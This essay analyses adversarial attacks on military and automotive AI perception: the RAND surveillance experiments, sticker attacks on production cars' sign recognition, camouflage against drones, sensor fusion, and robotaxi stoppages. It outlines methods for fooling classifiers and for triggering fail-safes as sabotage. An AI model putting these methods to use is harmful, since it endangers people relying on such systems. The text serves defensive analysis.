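In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett, Lohn and colleagues at RAND asked in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* whether an army could use such attacks in the field. They imagined a US force, Blue, searching for something valuable that belongs to an enemy, Red. Blue has cameras, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and works at night. AI programs analyse all three, a fusion system combines the results, and people check whatever it reports.

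Red can try to hide the object or use decoys to cause false alarms. The researchers tested only hiding, because time and money were short and their sponsor preferred it. They also left out attacks that change data inside Blue's network, since an intruder with that access could do worse things than alter pixels. Red therefore had to change something in the physical world.

Their first experiment measured how much Red needs to know. They trained a small network that classified 73 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, then attacked it digitally with the fast gradient sign method.

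| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attack was only 10 percentage points less effective when Red had to use a substitute for Blue's network. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that the substitute came out very similar to the original. Blurring Red's training images to imitate a different camera raised accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 percent.

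They also tried two defences. In one, Blue split its training data into three parts, trained a model on each and kept two in reserve in case Red stole the first. With less data, each model was weaker, and accuracy under the uninformed attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. In the other, Blue scrambled the pixels in a way Red couldn't easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective but lowered accuracy without an attack by 20 percent. They did not test what happens once Red learns of the defence, which is when most published defences have failed.

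For the second experiment, they drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models, using colours that a printer can reproduce. The patches cut detection almost to zero when added digitally to the models' own test images. But in the real footage, the patches only sometimes stopped a model from locating the Jeep properly. At 100 feet, for example, one model detected it as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared.

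Military surveillance aircraft fly much higher and may look from 250 kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, so Red could hide only things that rarely move. Red can't choose the angle of view either.

They add that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would not hide a moving vehicle, because at 30 frames a second Blue would still identify it in one frame every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. The researchers acknowledge in a note that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. Real misses tend to cluster, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

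The radar test used corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can appear on radar as an object of 500 square metres. When Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on military vehicles, the model's average precision, a score that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, fell from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors raised the score to 56 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Red could also hide a vehicle completely behind larger reflectors or transmit false echoes, but those methods would fool human analysts too and have little to do with AI.

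For intercepted speech, the researchers compared an adversarial attack with three crude ways of spoiling a recording. The target was a program that identified Mandarin speakers by voice.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by a tenth reduced accuracy significantly, and listeners could not hear the change. Comparing this with the adversarial attack is unfair, because Carlini and Wagner designed that attack to fool transcription programs, not to disguise a speaker. It could make a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But when the researchers sent recordings over a real radio link, static prevented the program from transcribing even the unaltered ones.

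Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than the academic literature implies. An attacker needs a lot of knowledge, has to get the pattern in front of the sensor at the right size and angle, and can often do better with something simpler, such as static. They were less confident about audio attacks. A newer one, FAKEBOB, had worked through the air without access to the model, though mostly in quiet rooms.

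The conclusion is well supported for a high-flying aircraft that looks for a hidden object with several sensors, but it has little bearing on false alarms. To stay hidden, Red has to succeed from every angle for as long as Blue is looking, whereas a decoy needs to succeed only once to use up a human checker's time. Enough decoys could force Blue to ignore the system altogether. The researchers' one counterargument is that every decoy Blue discovers is a new training example.

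### Stickers on road signs

Cars view objects from much closer than surveillance aircraft do, so distance protects them less. Researchers have fooled sign-recognition models with stickers and posters, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also lists attacks that use projectors, lasers and shadows. To make a sticker work in the street, attackers look for a pattern that succeeds on average across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. They use a similar averaging method against defences that make random choices.

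Most of these demonstrations used research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks, meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, on four production cars from the 2023 or 2024 model years. The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they made the stickers using two public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright sunshine, and repeated every test three times.

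Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the attacks' inventors tested transfer between models. Drivers can't tell whether their car is vulnerable, and the right sticker can fool a vulnerable car consistently despite the low overall rate.

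The researchers think the cars' memory may explain many of the failures. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there until they had passed the place where it had stood. Hiding a sign from such a car therefore requires the attack to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while making the car detect a false sign requires only one success. If there are $n$ opportunities for detection and the attack has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding at each, a hiding attack succeeds with probability $p^n$ and a false-sign attack with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

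A hiding attack that must work at all ten moments, with a 90 percent chance at each, succeeds overall in only 35 percent of cases. A false sign needs to work only once, so a 10 percent chance at each moment gives it a 65 percent chance overall. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

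But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. On the production cars, the researchers tested only attacks that hide signs, although their own analysis suggests that false signs would be more dangerous. The RAND study left the same gap.

### What armies have tried

Such tactics have been photographed in war, but their results are unclear. In 2023, Russia began covering parked bombers with car tyres. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane from above if it has tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation of the tactic's purpose, but Moore's explanation was about models in general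 and doesn't show that tyres have made any missile miss. Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground, probably as decoys.

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks covered in white stripes or swirls. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares them to the "dazzle" patterns the British navy painted on ships in the First World War to make their range and course hard to judge. Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation at the University of Texas, explains in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a striped truck no longer resembles the pictures a drone's classifier learned from. Laboratory attackers compute their patterns against a particular model, but the painters don't seem to have done this. The attack is untargeted, because it succeeds if the classifier gives any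 answer other than "truck".

RAND's argument about distance is weaker here, because drones that attack trucks come close to them, and broad stripes over a whole vehicle should remain visible from further away than the details of a printed patch. But its argument about sensors still applies. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), points out that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry thermal cameras too, and paint doesn't hide an engine's heat. One Russian blogger who reported the stripes doubted that they would affect modern algorithms at all.

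People also limit the damage, because human operators still fly the drones on the battlefield remotely, according to UT Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). A striped truck is easier for them to spot than a green one. Newdick adds that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

### Two sensors are better than one, up to a point

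A thermal camera helps against paint because it and an ordinary camera fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 percent of objects. If their failures are independent, only 1 percent of objects ($0.1 \times 0.1$) are missed by both.

Some causes affect both. Heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a radar signal, and two models trained on the same kinds of scene may both be confused by a new one. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which a shared cause makes both sensors fail, and let $q$ be each sensor's separate chance of failing in the remaining cases. Then

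$$c + (1-c)\,q = 0.10 \qquad\qquad P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^2$$

The first equation keeps each sensor's total failure rate at 10 percent. The table shows what happens to the pair.

| Cases with a shared cause | Each sensor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 5 in 100 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 10.0% |

A shared cause in only one case in 100 nearly doubles the joint failures. An engineer who tests each sensor separately would measure a 10 percent failure rate in every row and could not tell the rows apart.

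An attacker can turn a rare failure into a certain one. If a patch always makes the camera miss an object but doesn't affect the radar, the pair misses the object whenever the radar does, which is 10 percent of the time. That is ten times as often as before the attack, but a camera alone would miss it every time.

This assumes that the system reports an object when either sensor detects one. Under that rule, an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling only one sensor. If the system instead requires both sensors to agree, false alarms are harder to cause, but an attacker can hide an object by blinding just one sensor.

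If a system takes a majority vote of three sensors, an attacker usually has to fool two of them. If each sensor errs independently 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If an attacker completely controls one sensor, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two errs, which happens 19 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, since a printed patch doesn't fool a radar, but they warn that a majority vote among the sensors may not be enough. They cite an accident that didn't involve an attack. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed.

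The software then made the errors worse by discarding the woman's earlier positions and treating her as a new object each time it changed her classification, which it did at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision.

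An untargeted attack on software like Uber's original version could do serious harm just by making the labels change repeatedly. A fusion system that tracks objects by position, whatever their label, removes much of that danger without making any of the models more robust.

### Alarms and people who answer them

Disagreement between sensors is a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more such warnings by running the same image through detection models at several sizes. A patch's effect depends on its scale, so it is unlikely to fool all of them. They also looked for signs of tampering in the sound recordings. On a plot of the recordings' main statistical differences, the static, quiet and low-rate versions formed separate groups, but the adversarial recordings were much harder to tell from normal ones. This kind of check may therefore catch crude interference more easily than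 a careful attack, as many detectors of adversarial images did.

Most systems respond to an alarm by asking a person or by stopping, but people can't always answer quickly enough. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which CleanTechnica reprinted under the same title (2025), describes a power cut in December 2025 that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some held up traffic while they waited.

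Suppose, for example, that 20 workers can together answer 40 requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10. If a blackout raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. A test on an ordinary day would find no problem, because the workers would have spare capacity.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the mobile network was also down, so the blackout both confused the cars and cut them off from the people who were supposed to help. As in the two-sensor example, a single cause affected both the system and its backup, which in this case was a human. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former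 adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in a report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should require backup remote operations for such emergencies.

### When stopping is the damage

A fail-safe design puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong. For a lift or a factory robot, that state is usually a standstill. This works well against an attacker who wants the machine to hurt someone. But an attacker who wants it out of action only has to trigger the fail-safe, which may be much easier than controlling the machine. They can do this by lowering the model's confidence, without fooling it into a wrong answer.

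Stopping may not be safe either. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. They did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into the traffic (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some waited up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) records no injuries.

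The police called it a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day. EVMagz, a car website, cites unnamed industry insiders who say a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars.

The stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco show what a successful attack could achieve, though neither is a recorded attack. In San Francisco, stopped cars blocked emergency vehicles, and Gioino quotes the head of the city's emergency department complaining that public safety officers had to move them. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the operator treats each car separately. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan stoppage,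 a suspension that also hit Baidu's competitors. Holding back a whole industry by briefly stopping one company's cars would appeal to a saboteur.

### Failing in stages

The usual answer is graceful degradation, which means that a system in trouble gives up its abilities one at a time and keeps the most important ones for as long as it can. A robotaxi that becomes unsure could move through these stages:

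1. Slow down and follow simple rules, such as treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop.
2. Finish the trip by an easier route, or drive to the nearest place where it can park.
3. Stop where it is, but only if moving would be more dangerous.

An attacker who triggers the first stage slows the taxi but doesn't make it block the road. Lower speed also makes the remaining errors less dangerous, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car travelling at 15 kilometres an hour needs about a tenth of the distance to stop that it needs at 50.

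Waymo did some of this during the blackout. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it announced an update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively".

The update makes the car harder to stall because it asks for help less often, but this also gives people fewer chances to catch its mistakes. An attacker would then find it harder to cause a traffic jam but easier to cause a crash. Designers can reduce this trade-off by requiring more confidence at higher speeds, so that the car may act on a doubtful judgement at walking pace but not at full speed.

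Each stage also needs to work when the one above it has failed. A car that parks itself only on instructions from a control room will stay in the road when the network goes down. In the war in Ukraine, jamming has repeatedly cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, which pushed developers towards drones that could steer themselves. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown, notes in the article carried by Modern Ghana that Ukraine has also returned to an older method, connecting some drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't break the cable, and stripes that confuse a classifier don't confuse the pilot. The drone therefore still works, although the cable restricts how it can fly.

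### Electronic warfare and the speed of replacement

Zhang and colleagues draw their main lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War. Each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment, so no device stayed effective for long. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice when a device had stopped being effective and replace it with a better one.

They apply the same cycle to AI. Developing a corrected model takes days to weeks, sending it out may take hours, and training people to use new tactics takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack is the least predictable, because it depends on luck, how often someone checks the results, and statistical alarms.

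If the enemy changes its pattern every $C$ days and the defender needs $R$ days to notice and respond, the attack works for roughly this share of the time:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{R}{C}\right)$$

If the attacker introduces a new pattern every 60 days and the defender responds in 15, the attack works a quarter of the time. If the response takes six months, the attack always works. Moore made the same complaint about the tyres, saying that a developer might spend six months teaching a model to recognise a plane with tyres on it, and the next day the enemy could put something else on the wings. Moore therefore wants soldiers near the front to be able to label new pictures and retrain the models themselves.

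An enemy can repaint its trucks quickly, but Humphreys estimates that retraining a classifier would take thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Rushing the retraining is also risky. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may start to flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The paint would then have caused false alarms that the enemy didn't plan.

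The comparison with radar is least reassuring for attacks that hide things. A truck that a drone fails to notice leaves no error for anyone to find, as Zhang and colleagues concede, so the defender may not know that the cycle has begun. Random malfunctions are noticed much sooner, which should make them easier to counter, but the second step in the cycle is to withdraw the equipment, and an attacker who causes malfunctions wants that. The attacker then benefits until a replacement arrives.

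Keeping a spare model ready would shorten that time only if the same attack did not work on the spare. In RAND's test, models trained on a third of the data did even worse than the original against an attacker who knew nothing about them. A better backup is one that works differently, such as a thermal camera or a pilot connected by cable.
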